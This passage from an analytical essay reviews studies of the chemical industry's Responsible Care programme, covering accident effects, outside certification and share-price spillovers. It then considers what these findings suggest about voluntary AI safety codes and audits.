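Both adjusted estimates favour the programme, but one is more than four times the other. The larger one implies that, without the programme, members would have had nearly four times as many accidents per plant as non-members. Some excess is plausible, because members' plants were bigger and had more workers who could be injured. But another result suggests that the instrumental estimates are unreliable. Of the 304 accidents, 212 either involved process safety, such as leaks and explosions, or involved breaches of rules related to the programme's codes. The estimates imply that, without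 the programme, members would have had 6.70 of these accidents per 100 plants a year but only 4.31 accidents of all kinds. At least one figure must be far from correct, because the second total includes every accident counted in the first. Both effects are statistically significant only at the 10% level.

The instrument was the share of a firm's toxic emissions that counted as hazardous air pollutants. Federal law required strict controls on these pollutants, so a firm with a high share already had to do much of what the pollution code required and could join at little extra cost. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that the share has no direct effect on accidents. Burning off a gas before it leaves the plant is different from guarding machinery or preventing a build-up of pressure, and separate agencies regulate the two. The pollutants can make workers ill, but usually only after years of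 exposure.

This is convincing about the pollution controls but less so about the chemicals. Hazardous air pollutants include chlorine and phosgene, both once used as weapons, and a firm that handles more of these substances may run more dangerous plants whether or not it joins. That would make the programme look less effective than it was. If the controls came with newer and safer equipment, the programme would look more effective than it was. The researchers adjusted for each plant's toxic pollution, which is only a rough guide to its risk of an explosion.

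It is unclear whether the instrument raises or lowers membership. In the original study, a higher share of hazardous pollutants made firms more likely to join. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2017), in an appendix to *The Effects of Third Party Certification on Voluntary Self-Regulation of Accidents*, found the opposite in data from 1996 to 2010. They had expected this, reasoning that firms already paying for compulsory controls would not want further costs. Both explanations are reasonable, and both could be true of different firms. If so, the instrument would push some firms into the programme and keep others out, which would violate the monotonicity condition.

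Li and colleagues also re-estimated the accident model on later data and found no significant benefit. They inferred that the programme had helped only early on or that the rest of the industry had caught up. The results in their appendix only weakly support this inference. The estimate for the whole later period is about as large as the original (−0.63 compared with −0.54, on the model's own scale), but its standard error is twice as big, so it could easily reflect the same benefit measured less precisely.

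### Compulsory outside certification

From 2005, the association required every member to have an outside auditor certify its management system. This resembles going from publishing an AI safety framework to hiring someone to check compliance with it. Li and colleagues used difference-in-differences to compare accidents at members' and non-members' plants before and after the requirement. The design is stronger because the rule applied to all members, so the timing of a firm's certification didn't depend on whether it had had a bad year.

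Their 2014 working paper covered 1,460 plants from 1995 to 2010. The estimated effect of certification was an increase of 0.09 accidents per 100 plants a year, with a standard error of 0.27 and a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.44 to +0.62. Members averaged 0.81 accidents per 100 plants a year over the whole period, so the result is compatible with both no effect and certification having prevented about half of their accidents. The sample contained only 150 accidents, 55 of them at members' plants.

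A separate estimate for each year showed a significant benefit in 2009, when members had no accidents. But members also had no accidents in 2004, the year before the requirement began.

The published version, *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018), used a smaller sample of 1,136 plants and again found no significant average effect. Correcting for firms' choice to join didn't change this, though some of the corrected estimates were too imprecise to be useful. In the appendix, one instrumental-variable estimate of the effect on injuries is 0.74, with a standard error of 18.6.

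Two of the researchers' assumptions may have hidden a benefit or distorted the comparison. They counted all members as certified from 2005, although members had until the end of 2007 to obtain their first certificate. They also assumed that firms on the membership lists in both 2001 and 2005 had stayed members throughout, because the association refused repeated requests for the lists from 2002 to 2004.

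According to Li and colleagues' working paper, Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) had found that certification reduced members' emissions. Li and colleagues therefore suggested that audits help where a voluntary programme is failing, as with pollution, but add little where firms already have good reasons to act, as with accidents. The published version of the 2013 study, *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019), covered 821 plants and found no discernible average effect on emissions, which removed the main support for that suggestion. The American Chemistry Council still requires the audits, and its *Responsible Care Overview* presents them as a reason to trust the programme.

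### How one firm's accident hurt the others

Chemical firms had created the programme partly because one company's disaster had damaged them all. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), measured this kind of spillover with share prices. For 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000 that injured or killed someone, they compared how the shares of other firms with chemical operations moved over the next five days with what would be expected from the market's overall movement.

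Before Bhopal, an average accident lowered the share prices of other firms in the same line of business by about 0.3%. The loss was about 1.1% between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, and negligible after the programme began.

Barnett and King found no sign that reactions weakened steadily with time, as would be expected if memories of Bhopal had simply faded. The improvement was also concentrated in accidents at members' plants. Before the programme, an accident at a firm in the association cost other firms about 0.8 percentage points more than an accident elsewhere. Afterwards, it cost them slightly less than an accident elsewhere. Barnett and King think openness explains the change, since members gave thousands of plant tours and coordinated their response when something went wrong.

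The study is less precise than one would expect from 30,751 share-price movements, because all the firms were reacting to the same 92 accidents. Only about 4% of the observations come from before Bhopal, and these probably cover only a handful of accidents.

When another firm had an accident, members' shares were no better protected than non-members'. Comparing the two groups would therefore have shown no benefit, even if the programme had protected the whole industry. Investors' calm also doesn't prove safety, because the programme seems to have repaired the industry's reputation during years when members were cutting their emissions no faster than other firms. A voluntary code that makes the public less likely to punish every company for one company's accident may also weaken the pressure on all of them to prevent the next one.

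### Why the answers differ

The studies disagree partly because they measured different outcomes, accidents and pollution. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran note that preventing accidents saves a firm money on insurance and lawsuits, and that managers can do a lot to prevent them just by being attentive. Cutting pollution often means rebuilding part of a plant, and at the time several of the chemicals on the register had no legal limits. A programme without penalties could plausibly reduce accidents while leaving pollution unchanged. It is harder to see why it would raise pollution, unless membership protected firms from pressure to clean up.

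The estimates also describe different firms and different decisions.

| Study | Outcome and period | Whose behaviour the estimate describes |
|---|---|---|
| King and Lenox, fixed effects | Emissions, 1990–1996 | Firms that joined or left in those years |
| Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, instruments | Pollution, 1988–2001 | Firms whose membership depended on the instruments, such as conditions at their other plants |
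| Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, matching | Accidents, 1988–2001 | Members that resembled some non-members |
| Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, instrument | Accidents, 1988–2001 | All members, extrapolated from those whose choice the instrument changed |
| Li and colleagues, difference-in-differences | Accidents, 1996–2010 | Existing members that had to add an audit |

The certification result is consistent with the finding that membership reduced accidents. A firm may have gained most of the benefit when it first joined, leaving little for an audit to improve 15 years later.

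### What carries over to AI developers

The history of Responsible Care suggests that companies that sign a safety code may not be the careful ones. Its members polluted more than their peers at the start and had more accidents per plant. An AI code that likewise lets developers set their own targets and grade themselves could also attract risky companies. In AI, though, the more careful developers may be the ones that sign, because frontier developers are few and prominent, and outsiders examine each one far more closely than anyone examined a typical chemical plant.

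Outside audits may also fail to fix a weak code. The chemical audits checked a firm's management system, much as certificates for the workplace standard OHSAS 18001 do, and researchers could not detect an effect on accidents or emissions. An auditor who checks only whether an AI developer has followed its own framework does similar work. The chemical results are much weaker evidence about testers who attack a model to find flaws.

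Most of these methods would be hard to repeat with AI developers. The chemical researchers could compare similar members and non-members because they had data on thousands of plants, and even then 150 accidents were too few to rule out a large benefit from certification. They could use conditions at a firm's other plants as an instrumental variable because plants in different places face different local pressures. A developer's models offer no close equivalent, since they mostly come from the same staff and reach customers everywhere.

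The biggest difference is that AI has no register like the one for chemical emissions. Chemical plants had to report their emissions under their own names, whether or not they belonged to the programme, and this reporting began two years before the programme did. King and Lenox wrote that a study like theirs would be "almost impossible" in many industries. The planned state totals of AI incidents will be anonymous. Researchers will have no comparable record of the companies that signed the White House agreement from before the agreed audits, unless those companies release one from their own files.
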